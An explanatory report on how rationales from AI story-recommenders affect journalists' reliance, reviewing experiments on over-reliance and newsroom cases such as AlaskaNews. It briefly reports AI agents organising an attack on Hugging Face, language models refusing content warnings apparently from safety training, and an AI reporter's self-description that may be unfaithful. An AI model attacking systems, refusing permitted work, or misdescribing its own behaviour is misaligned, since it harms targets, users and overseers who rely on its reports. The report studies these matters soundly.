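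That limit matters for any adjustment. Even if Eastmere's editor gives "landfill" the highest possible weight, the software won't bring up an inspection report it never collected. Meta has measured something similar on Instagram. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows people a list of the interests it has inferred about them and lets them add or remove entries. In a randomised test, the researchers switched off parts of the system one after another to see how each affected people who had just added an interest. Same-day delivery of matching videos fell by 13.7 percentage points when the system stopped searching specifically for them, and by 8.7 when it stopped boosting them in the ranking. The sizes depend partly on the order in which the researchers removed the parts.

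These are a company's figures about its own product, and people scrolling through videos want different things than an editor does. But the list suggests that people can check a system's assumptions about them when the system writes those assumptions in plain words. When 393 users reviewed the interests shown to them, they rated about 88.5% accurate.

An editor's adjustment also has to keep its effect over time. In Kulesza and colleagues' hockey program, raising a word's importance worked like adding imaginary messages that contained it. If an editor's boost for "methane" counts as five extra appearances in covered papers, it makes a big difference when the word has five actual appearances but almost none when it has 500. The program recalculated the boost as new examples came in so that it kept its relative strength. Meta's system stores people's edits separately from its predictions, so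 a later prediction can't silently undo them.

Editorial rules, such as an expiry time for weather stories, are the most predictable of the four because they do exactly what someone has written. But a rule doesn't compare papers with each other. If Eastmere's tool must always list papers about contaminated land, the routine monthly readings from a safe site will take one of the ten places every time.

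Prompt edits are the easiest to write, but their effects are the hardest to predict. The closest evidence is *SteerEval*, in which Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested written profiles of people's taste in films. They added a sentence to each profile asking for more or less of something, then ranked 100 films, half of which fitted the description. They measured how often a film that fitted ranked above one that didn't.

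When a language model scored the films, asking for less of a topic lowered that figure by about 2.7 percentage points, a small effect for a direct request. The other method compared the overall meaning of the profile with that of each film's description, and there asking for less raised the figure by 4.7 points. This is probably because a profile containing "does not want to see mystery movies" is still partly about mystery movies, so it resembles them more than before. A newsroom tool that ranks documents by similarity could likewise rank documents about parking permits higher after a journalist writes "no parking permits".

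Zhou and colleagues also had to leave out 53 of 128 content warnings because language models often misread or rejected them, probably as a result of safety training. Reporters who cover abuse or violent crime could have the same problem. The edits were simulated, and the language model was small. A larger model may follow such instructions more reliably.

Journalists may not be able to make these changes themselves. *Bridging the Tech-Editorial Gap*, a study of two Scandinavian news organisations, found that developers and data scientists held a powerful position and that journalists lacked sustained collaboration with them. An editor who has to file a request and wait three weeks will probably keep overruling the same bad suggestion.

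### Checking past cases first

An adjustment applies to every later document, including kinds the editor wasn't thinking of. Suppose she is tired of parking permits and adds "give less weight to parking" to the prompt. Two months later, the council sells a car park built over an old fuel depot, and the tool ranks the sale near the bottom. Because the list has only ten places, even a good change removes one document for each one it adds.

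She can check for such damage before making the change by running the old and new versions on past papers. Suppose the newspaper has kept 300 of them, and its editors judged 30 worth covering. The old version listed 18 of the 30, and the new one lists 19. The new version gained three stories but lost two, including the closure of a care home.

The gain is also so small that it could easily be luck. If each of the five papers that changed had been equally likely to move either way, the new version would have gained at least three of them half the time. If it had gained nine and lost one, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since chance alone would produce a result at least that good only about 1% of the time. With a language model, she should again run both versions several times.

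The papers that led to the change should not count towards the result, because she wrote the change to fix them. She also needs to set aside some old papers for a final check. If she tests ten revisions of the prompt on the same 300 papers, she may end up with one that suits those papers but not next month's.

This check works without explanations from the tool. *Users & Machine Learning-based Curation Systems* recommends audits, which test a system through its outputs, as an important alternative to explanations. Its own audit found that YouTube's recommender favoured popular content.

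Past verdicts can be wrong too. If the old version ranked a newsworthy paper fortieth and nobody opened it, the archive may list it as not worth covering, and a new version that ranks it in the top ten will appear to have made a mistake. The editor should read the papers that have newly reached the top ten before she rejects the change.

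## What do experiments with other users add?

Experiments with the general public suggest that people accept an AI's suggestion more often when it comes with a reason, whether the suggestion is right or wrong. The main exception is when the explanation lets them spot a mistake much faster than they could on their own. Most of the participants were crowdworkers, and none chose stories for a newspaper. But most of these experiments had far more people in each group than the eight to ten journalists in Schmitt and colleagues' study, and several analyzed responses to the AI's right and wrong answers separately.

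### More agreement, right or wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks. Some decided whether beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, others did the same with book reviews, and the rest answered multiple-choice logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each version of each task.

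In many earlier studies the AI was much better than its users, so people could improve just by agreeing with it. Bansal and colleagues picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the law questions. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, which is its estimate of the chance that it is right. The rest also saw an explanation. The reviews came with highlighted phrases, and the law questions came with an argument of at most two sentences, which is very close to a rationale. One of the researchers condensed the arguments for correct answers from a textbook, and the team wrote equally concise ones for the wrong answers.

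The AI's answers improved accuracy, but the explanations added no measurable benefit. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time when working alone, 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when also shown highlighted reasons. Explanations did not help significantly on the other two tasks either.

This average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the hypothetical example of 100 suggestions, rationales likewise raised acceptance of both good and bad suggestions.

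One cause is that there is a good argument for almost any answer. Another is that people read the explanation instead of the material. If a review opened with praise and ended with a complaint, a participant could stop reading at the highlighted praise. Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of participants' comments. In 42% of those about explanations, participants mentioned using them, but in only 5% did they mention using them to check the AI's reasoning. An editor with ten suggestions to review and a meeting in five minutes has even more reason to read only the rationale.

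Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw its reasons did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, so Bansal and colleagues suspect they learned to rely on it less. If so, a rationale is less dangerous to a reporter who knows her subject well than to a general reporter covering for a colleague.

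Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every item and paid bonuses for accuracy, which should have encouraged care. A reporter, by contrast, may wait weeks to learn that a lead was bad, and she will rarely find out that she rejected a good one.

### When a language model explains a wrong answer

Bansal's team wrote the law arguments themselves because no software could produce reasonable ones at the time. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The researchers gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. For each claim, the model read ten relevant Wikipedia passages, gave a verdict and explained it in a short paragraph. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

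Sixteen people saw each version. The table shows how often they judged a claim correctly.

| What participants saw | Claims where the model was right | Claims where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| The model's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

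When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently didn't suspect a problem. Many told the researchers that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

People who caught a wrong explanation mostly did so by noticing that it contradicted itself. For example, the model labeled as false a claim about where a man died and was buried, then gave details that confirmed it. Current models probably contradict themselves less often, so fewer of their explanations are wrong, but readers have less to help them spot the errors that remain.

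Asking the model to argue both sides reduced over-reliance, but people then did worse on claims that the model had got right. The model could argue too convincingly for either side. For example, one false claim stated that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. The model wrote that he ranks third when told to explain why the claim was true, and that he ranks fifth when told to explain why it was false.

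Whether explanations work better than passages depends on how often the model is right. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, explanations and passages would lead to equally many correct judgements when the model was right about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right slightly more often than that. In Hagar and colleagues' test, however, a reporter gave high ratings to only half of the items that o3 rated highly. For a model that is right half the time, the figures in the table give 61% correct judgements with explanations and 66.5% with passages. These estimates are rough at best, since people who keep seeing mistakes may become more suspicious.

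Explanations have a much clearer advantage in speed. Participants took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the passages. In ten minutes, a person could judge about ten claims with explanations, getting seven right and three wrong, or four with passages, getting three right and one wrong. A reporter sifting leads may accept two more mistakes in return for four more correct decisions, but a homepage editor may not, because her mistakes reach readers.

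Showing the passages beside the explanation did not clearly solve the problem. People took 2.7 minutes per claim and were still right only 43% of the time when the model was wrong. But there were ten passages averaging 188 words, nearly 1,900 in all, so checking the explanation took a lot of reading. A single quoted line with a page number would be much quicker to check, but Si and colleagues did not test that.

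### When is a check worth the time?

Checking a suggestion costs time, and it saves time only if the suggestion is wrong and the check reveals it. A check therefore pays if

p × r × L > the time it takes,

where p is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, r is the chance that a check would find the error, and L is the time lost by following a wrong suggestion. Suppose 30% of a tool's suggestions are wrong, a check finds 80% of the errors, and a bad lead wastes 30 minutes. A check is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 30 = 7.2 minutes. Eastmere's editor should make a two-minute check but not a ten-minute one.

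She doesn't know p, so she relies on her impression of it, and a fluent rationale can change that impression without changing the suggestion. If the rationale makes her think the chance of an error is only 5%, the check seems worth 1.2 minutes and she skips it. The table shows how other changes would affect her decision.

| Situation | p as she sees it | r | L | Longest check that seems worthwhile |
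|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 0.30 | 0.8 | 30 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| Fluent rationale | 0.05 | 0.8 | 30 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Vague rationale that leaves her unsure what to check | 0.30 | 0.2 | 30 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Fluent rationale for a homepage placement that would take five hours to put right | 0.05 | 0.8 | 300 minutes | 12 minutes |

A rationale can also shorten the check. If it refers her to page 52, she may need only one minute instead of ten. That is less than 1.2 minutes, so the check seems worthwhile even if the fluent wording has made her less wary.

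Deadlines make checking even harder to justify. If a minute before the morning meeting is worth four in the afternoon, a two-minute check before the meeting takes the equivalent of eight afternoon minutes, which is more than the 7.2 it is worth. She may be right to skip it then, even though she would make the same check at three o'clock.

It can even be sensible to rely on a tool more than its mistakes seem to justify. If each check takes two minutes, checking saves time only when more than one in 12 suggestions is wrong. Suppose a tool improves from 30 wrong suggestions in every 100 to five, and the editor reasonably stops checking and follows every suggestion. She used to catch 24 of the 30 errors and follow the other six, and now she follows all five. Over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong suggestions she follows, has risen from 20% to 100%, but she wastes slightly less time on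 bad leads and saves 200 minutes of checking.

Editors don't do this arithmetic, and the formula leaves out checks that lead someone to reject a good story. But researchers can test its prediction that explanations will reduce over-reliance when they make checking much less work than doing the task unaided.

### Mazes with a visible mistake

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this prediction with 731 crowdworkers in five studies. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right in 80% of the mazes. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted on the maze. If the recommended exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

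In the main experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or in medium-sized ones, where the researchers had expected a difference. In the largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, the path reduced over-reliance, and people were more accurate with it than without it.

The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. Another group got the path as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which contain the same information but take much longer to check. In medium and large mazes, this group followed wrong answers more often than people who saw the highlighted path, and did no better than people who got no explanation. In a smaller test, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody followed a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true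 rate may well be above zero.

Higher stakes also helped. When 114 people could earn 50 cents for some correct mazes and one cent for others, they followed fewer wrong answers on the 50-cent mazes. This fits the formula, in which a greater loss makes a longer check worthwhile.

A 64-page planning file resembles a large maze, so an explanation should be useful there. But every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visibly wrong explanation, which isn't true of council papers. In Eastmere, a journalist could catch a wrong number of wells by checking page 52, much as a maze user could see a path run into a wall, but checking that page would not reveal an omission, such as the vents.

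### Can the reader verify the suggestion?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the same idea as a general explanation for the mixed results of such experiments. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. A highlighted path does this, but a list of the words that most influenced a score usually doesn't, because the list can describe the calculation perfectly even when the answer is wrong.

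Their standard for success is that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by this standard. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and all five met the standard. Of the 24 in which the explanation did not let people verify the answer, 21 failed. The other three met the standard, but the AI's answer and confidence had been enough without an explanation.

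The split looks almost too neat, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. They also acknowledge that verification is a matter of degree. One of their five successes is a quiz experiment that Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, appear to have listed earlier among those in which the person and the AI together did not outperform the AI alone.

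Si and colleagues' results also suggest that the effort of checking an answer matters, as well as whether checking is possible. People who had both the explanation and the passages could often have found the mistake, but they might have had to read 1,900 words to do so.

The argument implies that rationales can help newsrooms most with facts. A confident sentence about a story's importance may persuade an editor, but it gives her nothing to verify. Fok and Weld also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to single decisions, though that view applies better to leads than to homepage suggestions based on click data.

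Explanations can also affect people without helping them verify a suggestion. Fok and Weld review studies in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust, and cite one finding that this can happen regardless of its quality. An empty phrase such as "selected for its high news value" might therefore make a suggestion more acceptable without giving the editor anything to check.

### Readers judging news articles

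Studies of news readers use more familiar material. In *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles* (2019), Horne, Nevo and colleagues asked 654 crowdworkers to rate political news articles for reliability and bias on scales from 1 to 10. One group saw only the text. A second also saw an AI's estimate, such as a 17% chance that the article was reliable. A third saw the text, the estimate and the four features that influenced it most, with examples highlighted in the text.

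| Type of article and what participants rated | Text only | With AI estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable articles, for reliability (higher is better) | 6.64 | 7.34 | 7.10 |
| Unreliable articles, for reliability (lower is better) | 5.01 | 4.79 | 3.84 |
| Biased articles, for bias (higher is better) | 6.58 | 6.97 | 7.15 |
| Unbiased articles, for bias (lower is better) | 4.37 | 4.42 | 3.89 |

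The explanation made a significant difference beyond the bare estimate only for unreliable articles, perhaps because readers found it easier to accept a warning when they could see the emotional or one-sided wording behind it.

The improvement is weak evidence of calibrated reliance, however, because the AI was right about every article in the study. Someone who copied it blindly would have done very well. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations improve accuracy when the AI is right, so Horne and colleagues' results would be expected even if explanations only made people agree with the AI more often. A newsroom that tests rationales on a few of its tool's best suggestions would get similarly good results for the same reason.

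The articles were also clear-cut, because the researchers kept only those on which five raters, including four of the paper's authors, fully agreed. Journalists would probably have judged many of these articles correctly without help, as they did with Schmitt's news items, so they would have had less to gain from it.

### One bad story in a list

Newsroom recommenders usually present a list, and a bad suggestion may look better when it appears among good ones. Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *How Fake News Affect Trust*, studied this with 82 students at a German vocational school, most of them young men training for jobs in IT. The students first rated their trust in individual news stories from 0 to 10. They then rated lists of five new stories, which they believed a machine-learning system had selected for them.

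Lists of five stories with middling trust ratings got a median rating of 5. When one of the five was a story that other students had distrusted, the median was 4.5, which was not a significant difference. Lists of only distrusted stories got a 3. Heuer and Breiter suggest that untrustworthy stories may benefit from a trustworthy context.

The evidence for this is weak. Only 19 students rated the middling lists and 36 rated the lists with one distrusted story, so the study could easily have missed a real drop in trust. It is also hard to see how context could explain why lists with three middling stories, one distrusted story and one highly trusted story got a median of only 3, the same as the lists of distrusted stories.

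The students also had no explanations to read, so the study can't show whether rationales would have helped them spot the bad story. It does suggest that if editors give feedback on ten suggestions as one overall rating, that rating may barely change when one of the ten is badly wrong. Journalists who choose leads normally decide on each item separately, which should make a bad one easier to notice. But an editor who approves a whole homepage at a glance is in much the same position as the students.

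### Do people read the reasons they ask for?

Readers may want explanations and still not look at them. For *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?* (2017), ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues surveyed users of Blendle, a Dutch service that sold single articles and offered each subscriber a personal selection. They wrote to 541 people, and 120 replied. Of those, 65 wanted to know more about why the service had picked an article for them, and another 24 wanted this somewhat. Respondents had no clear preference among five formats, from a single reason ("Because you like politics") to a bar chart. People who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

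In a separate test, the researchers gave some of Blendle's users reasons for 24 days and compared them with users who got none. Both groups opened about the same number of articles. But to see a reason, users had to move the pointer over a small "i", and only 9.8% of them ever did. If the reasons had made those people open 10% more articles, the average for the whole group would have risen by only about 1%, which the test could easily have missed.

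The test shows that few people look for a hidden explanation. It doesn't show that people who asked for reasons then ignored them, because the survey involved a different group of users. An editor has more motive to look than a reader does, because she has to decide about each suggestion, but on deadline she has less time to open ten hidden explanations.

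## What goes wrong when editors rely too much on automated selection?

Editors who rely too much on automated selection can waste time on weak leads, print mistakes, and miss stories the software never showed them. Missed stories are probably the most serious harm, because editors may not notice them and no rationale can reveal them. Researchers have documented student journalists accepting an AI's mistakes, but most of the harms to story selection are still conjectured from how the software works.

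### Eleven major errors in a student newsroom

Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, followed a university newsroom's TikTok team for 14 weeks. Five students made short videos from articles the newsroom had already reported, with a faculty member as their editor. They used ReelFramer, a GPT-4-based tool that turns an article into a script with characters and a plot. The tool rewrote articles rather than selecting them, so the study shows how journalists treat an AI's suggestions but not how they choose stories.

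The editor logged 15 major errors, each of which required refilming the whole video. She attributed 11 to the AI and four to the students. She also attributed 15 of the 19 minor errors to the AI.

These figures don't show that the tool made the videos worse. The students used it for 20 of their 26 videos, so it had many more chances to introduce an error. The editor also attributed any incorrect information in an AI-drafted script to the AI, even when a student had edited the script. One student made three videos without the tool, and all three contained too little information to publish.

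The students accepted the errors, which is more revealing. The most common major error was a tone so positive that the video sounded like an advertisement. Students also kept phrases like "a little bird told me", which is not an acceptable way to attribute information in a news item. They can't have overlooked these lines, because they had to speak them on camera. When asked why they had kept them, they typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK."

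The students reported editing about half of each script. But the study doesn't count the mistakes they corrected, so it can't show what share of the AI's mistakes they let through.

Two professional television journalists who used the tool in a shorter study also accepted poor suggestions. Wang and colleagues think this is because journalists are not experts in making such videos and see the AI as an expert. In Schmitt and colleagues' experiment, journalists resisted wrong ratings better than crowdworkers did, but judging whether news is true was closer to their usual work. Reporters may therefore be most likely to accept poor suggestions on an unfamiliar beat, where a recommender is also most useful to them.

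The editor caught these errors before publication. Every student had to reshoot the first video completely, but later videos often needed less work. An editor can also catch problems in an article based on a bad suggestion because she has a draft to review, which she doesn't have when the software leaves out a good story and nobody writes it.

### From the rationale into the article

A false claim in a rationale can also end up in print. Suppose the rationale for paper 41 says that methane exceeded the limit in four wells, but the annex lists only two. A reporter copies the sentence into her pitch and later into her draft, where nothing shows that the number came from the tool. Her editor assumes that she checked it. We don't have a documented case of this happening with rationales, so it remains a conjecture, but something similar did happen with the students who filmed AI-written lines.

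A summary in words is harder to check than a number. In Editor and Publisher's *When AI spots a pattern in news coverage*, Jakub Leps of the company Newsmatics discusses an AI summary that described right-wing coverage of Jim Jordan, a US congressman, as "generally favorable". A reporter would have to trace that phrase back to the articles behind it before printing it. Leps was demonstrating a product for doing this, but his warning is useful without it: what looks like a widespread pattern may come from a handful of opinion articles, or from a single story that several publications ran. If a rationale reads "ten outlets are covering this" and eight of them ran the same agency report, there are only three separate reports.

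### Time spent on weak leads

A reporter who trusts a high score may spend hours on a lead that she could have rejected in a minute. In Hagar and colleagues' week-long trial, the reporter gave high ratings to only half of the items that o3 had rated highly. If the reporter had spent equal time following up each of those items, half of that time would have gone to leads the reporter considered weak. This loss of time is conjecture, because the reporter only rated the items.

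Checking every suggestion also takes time. *AI at work* (Gupta, 2026) reports a talk in which Ezra Eeman, who leads the AI in Media initiative at the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA, said that newsroom AI tools still require prompting, checking, editing and verification, and in many cases add steps instead of removing them. He was talking about AI tools in general, but a newsroom that thoroughly checks every suggestion from a recommender might save no time.

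### Stories that never reach the list

Before Eastmere's newspaper had a recommender, its reporter skimmed the titles of all 58 council papers. After a few months of good suggestions, she reads only the ten it recommends. If the software can't read a paper's scanned annex, or scores a paper too low, she will never see that paper. All ten rationales may be accurate and faithful, but they contain nothing about the other 48 papers.

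Using the tool won't show her what it misses either. If seven of the ten suggestions turn out well, she learns that its precision is 70%, but not how many newsworthy papers it left out. She may find out about a missed story only when a competitor publishes it, if ever. So her confidence in the tool can grow even while it misses a lot.

Tests outside working newsrooms show that such omissions happen. The San Francisco model's lists of ten left out 36% of the proposals that the *Chronicle* went on to cover. Reporters may also stop looking beyond the list. This is conjecture, but the way organisations describe these tools could encourage it. The US broadcaster Scripps writes that AI picks out the highlights of long council agendas, with page references, while "ensuring nothing important gets overlooked". Reporters can use the page references to check the highlights, but to find what the AI left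 out, someone would have to read the rest of the agenda, which is the work the tool is meant to save.

Some omissions are deliberate and easier to see than those caused by a low newsworthiness score, which come with no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, describes Redazione Zero, an Italian site where AI agents choose and write the news. Its public charter bans crime and court reporting, so anyone who reads the charter knows that a murder trial won't appear there.

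### AlaskaNews: publishing before an editor looks

At AlaskaNews, a local site launched in 2026, most stories appear before any editor could read a rationale for them. An AI agent called Walter picks and writes stories from council agendas, meeting recordings, public notices and other records. According to Marketplace's *Behind the screens* (2026), Walter has published thousands of articles, and the site carries about 20 very local items a day.

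Accounts of the human role differ. In KYUK's *This Alaska journalist interviewed an AI 'news reporter'* (2026), Nathaniel Herz, the executive editor of the *Anchorage Press*, who interviewed the AI reporter Walter, says the system posts stories without human intervention "in some cases". Chua (2026), in *Judgment Call*, writes that most go out automatically. Media Bias Fact Check's *Alaska News* summarises the site's own policy, under which software checks every draft before publication and editors hold some stories for review. They edit or review nearly every article, but mostly after it has gone online.

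Reviewing published articles can correct mistakes in them, but it can't reveal what the software didn't select. If Walter doesn't select a planning file about a leaking fuel tank, there is no article for an editor to review.

Herz's interview included an account of how Walter chooses stories. According to the answer that Chua quotes, Walter uses "news signals" such as votes, deadlines, spending, legal changes and conflict, and people also point it to tips and documents. This is a kind of explanation for the whole site, but it is a language model's description of its own behaviour, so it may be plausible without being faithful. Testing it would require comparing the records the system collected with the stories it published.

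The same comparison could help answer a question Herz raised about the founders' politics. One founder is a conservative pollster who has been a confidant of Alaska's governor, and another has worked for the governor as a communications aide. Media Bias Fact Check found no consistent political slant in the site's articles and rated it high for factual reporting, but noted that it has no long-term record yet. However, the site could also show a slant by leaving stories out, which a review of published articles can't detect.

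The more visible problem at AlaskaNews is volume. Herz objected that it publishes more than "any rational, healthy reader will want to sort through". When publishing another story costs almost nothing, the software can be less selective than an editor, and readers have to sort through more stories themselves.

A database that Kahn cites lists about 30 outlets built around AI in this way, but people still select stories at some of them. Three hours before *Wired*, the US site RuntimeWire published details of how OpenAI's agents had organised an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. RuntimeWire's founder had spotted the disclosure in a conference transcript and judged it newsworthy himself, and the AI system cross-checked it against other records. At Redazione Zero, no person approves the selection before publication. An AI editor explains the choices to readers in a daily editorial, which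 nobody in the newsroom has to approve.

### One tool in many newsrooms

If many newsrooms share a tool, they may all miss the same stories. This is conjecture, but 35 Norwegian newsrooms already had Djinn by February 2024. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the *Midcoast Villager*, a weekly in Maine, has partnered with a startup whose tool summarises public meetings, and that Patch, a network of US local news sites, is working on a similar one.

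Suppose five newspapers could all report on a regional hospital, and each misses 30% of the important stories about it. If they miss stories independently, the chance that all five miss a particular one is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0024

Suppose five newspapers in a region each miss 30% of stories, independently of one another. All five then miss the same story only about once in 400. If they all adopt the same recommender, which misses only 10%, and stop looking elsewhere, each paper finds more stories than before. But one story in ten now goes unreported throughout the region, because all five miss the same ones.

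Real editors have similar training and read each other's work, so they don't miss stories independently, and the loss would be smaller. A town with only one newspaper may have no loss of this kind. But if a shared tool underrates address changes, it could underrate them in every town that uses it. Newsrooms that set their own criteria, as Djinn's users partly can, are less exposed to this risk.

### When past choices train the next ranking

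A recommender that learns from a newspaper's choices can turn a slight preference into a large one. In an invented example, Eastmere's council publishes ten papers about schools and ten about contaminated land each quarter, all equally newsworthy. The newspaper has covered 60% of the school papers and 50% of the others. A model that learned only this difference would score every school paper slightly higher, so its top ten would contain all the school papers and none about contaminated land. If the editor picks only from that list, the next round of training data will contain no coverage of contaminated land.

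The effect would be less extreme with a real model, because it would use more than the topic and reporters also hear about stories from other people. But the rationale "similar to stories you have covered" would be faithful and still not alert the editor to the problem.

Bastian and colleagues note that news recommenders based on similar content tend to deliver more of the same. They are describing articles recommended to readers, and a similar feedback loop in the leads suggested to journalists is still a conjecture. However, some tools do learn from past choices, which such a loop would require. Spangher and colleagues trained their model on past coverage, and the editor of iTromsø has said that Djinn ranks documents using feedback from its users.

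### Writing for the score

Sources could also learn to write documents that score well. Bastian and colleagues point out that popularity rankings are easy to manipulate with artificial clicks, and sources might do something similar with words, though this is conjecture. A press officer who knows that a tool gives higher scores to controversy and large numbers of people could easily open a routine announcement with "Thousands of residents face uncertainty". This might well raise the score, since irrelevant labels changed the verdicts of the small models that Tapwal and colleagues tested. The rationale might then repeat the phrase as the reason for the high score, and the press officer's claim would look like the tool's independent judgement.

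Council officials who want a landfill to go unnoticed could call it "site 14" and put the methane readings in a scanned annex. Dull titles already hide stories from reporters, as they did at iTromsø before it adopted Djinn. A reporter who opens the file can still find the readings, but she is less likely to open it if the tool gives it a low score.

### What editors miss without the software

Editors who ignore a recommender miss stories too, often because they don't have enough staff. In another article, Columbia Journalism Review reports that the number of journalists in Maine has fallen from 2,600 to just over 700 in 25 years, while the state holds hundreds if not thousands of public meetings. Reporters at the *Midcoast Villager* can read AI summaries of meetings in towns as small as the island of North Haven and look further into those that interest them. Seitz-Wald of the *Villager*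 said the newspaper had never had the staff to cover all those towns and never would. Without the summaries, its reporters would probably learn less about many of these meetings.

Human selection can also be biased. Chua cites *The New York Times*, which served LGBT people poorly in the 1970s and 1980s. When Chua ran *The Asian Wall Street Journal*, its roughly 80 journalists had to leave many promising ideas unpursued. Chua sees much of what editors call news judgement as a reasonable response to limits on staff, space and readers' attention. The automated stories at AlaskaNews may be worse than a reporter's, but Chua argues that without them there would often be no story at all.

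To compare the two risks in Eastmere with invented numbers, suppose six of the 58 council papers are newsworthy. The reporter would find three of them by skimming all the titles. The recommender's list includes four of the six, two of which she would have found herself. If she distrusts the tool and ignores its list, she gets three stories, and if she reads only the list, she gets four. If she reads the list and also skims the other 48 titles, she gets five. At ten seconds a title, that skimming takes her eight minutes.

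## How should a newsroom design and test rationales?

A newsroom should put a quoted passage beside each rationale, then test whether this leads its journalists to reject more bad suggestions. Testing matters because sensible ideas often fail. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, finds mixed results for the usual ways of improving it, several of which made no difference or did harm. Testing also matters because nearly all the evidence on design comes from people who were not journalists and were not choosing stories.

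### Quote the passage and link to it

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The AI's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
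|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw an explanation agreed more with right and wrong answers alike. Links did what a newsroom wants, since agreement rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones. But with an explanation added to the links, people followed wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither. Over all the questions, people were right 52.6% of the time with links alone, 51.5% with both and 47.7% with an explanation alone. (The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so journalists would probably follow fewer wrong answers than this.)

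People clicked on at least one of the links in only 22 to 28% of cases, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on any. Some wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible. A page reference that nobody opens could likewise make a bad suggestion look well supported.

People check more when the evidence is closer. The 208 crowdworkers in *Show me the evidence* could open two documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Of these, 64% opened both for every claim they judged, and only three people never opened either. However, a written explanation made people less thorough. Of those without one, 83% opened everything, compared with 55 to 57% of those with one. The explanations did not significantly change how often people followed wrong verdicts. Since everyone had the documents, the study can't show how much having them helped.

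Some evidence also favors highlighting a passage over writing a rationale. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested both with tutors and crowdworkers making decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlights had no significant effect on it.

The quotation should therefore be visible without a click, with a link that opens the document at that passage. At normal reading speed, a 30-word quotation takes about eight seconds, so ten of them add less than a minute and a half to the morning's reading. Software can compare each quotation with the document word for word and remove any that doesn't match. That would catch invented quotations, but not an accurate one that omits the vents mentioned on the next page.

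### Add a reason against the suggestion

A rationale that only supports the suggestion gives the reporter no counterargument to consider. Si and colleagues found that showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance on the model, but also made them less accurate at judging claims when the model was right.

The reason against must give journalists grounds to doubt the tool's own suggestion. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compared the AI's choice with an alternative. People followed wrong suggestions about as often as with one-sided explanations, even when they had made their own choice first and the explanation told them why the AI's was better. The researchers suspect that such an explanation is especially persuasive because it addresses the person's own decision.

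For the landfill story, a useful reason against would be "Readings fell to normal after the town installed vents (page 53)". A vague reason such as "May need further reporting" applies to every lead, and a reporter who has seen it 50 times will probably stop reading that line. If the software finds nothing in the document that weakens the story, it should leave the line empty, because a language model told to produce a doubt will usually produce one. The extra sentence takes a few seconds to read per suggestion, and it will make some good leads look weaker than they are. It is still unclear whether it helps journalists choose leads.

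### Ask for a first judgement

People who make their own decision before seeing an AI's suggestion should find it easier to notice when the suggestion is wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 crowdworkers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Of the designs tested, one made participants decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them click to see it, and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

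When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with these designs, compared with 64% when the suggestion and explanation appeared at once. The 48% combines all three designs, which did not differ significantly, so the drop can't be attributed to the first judgement alone. Across all meals, people identified the right ingredient about equally often with the designs (57%) and without them (56%), so they probably did slightly worse with the designs on meals that the AI got right.

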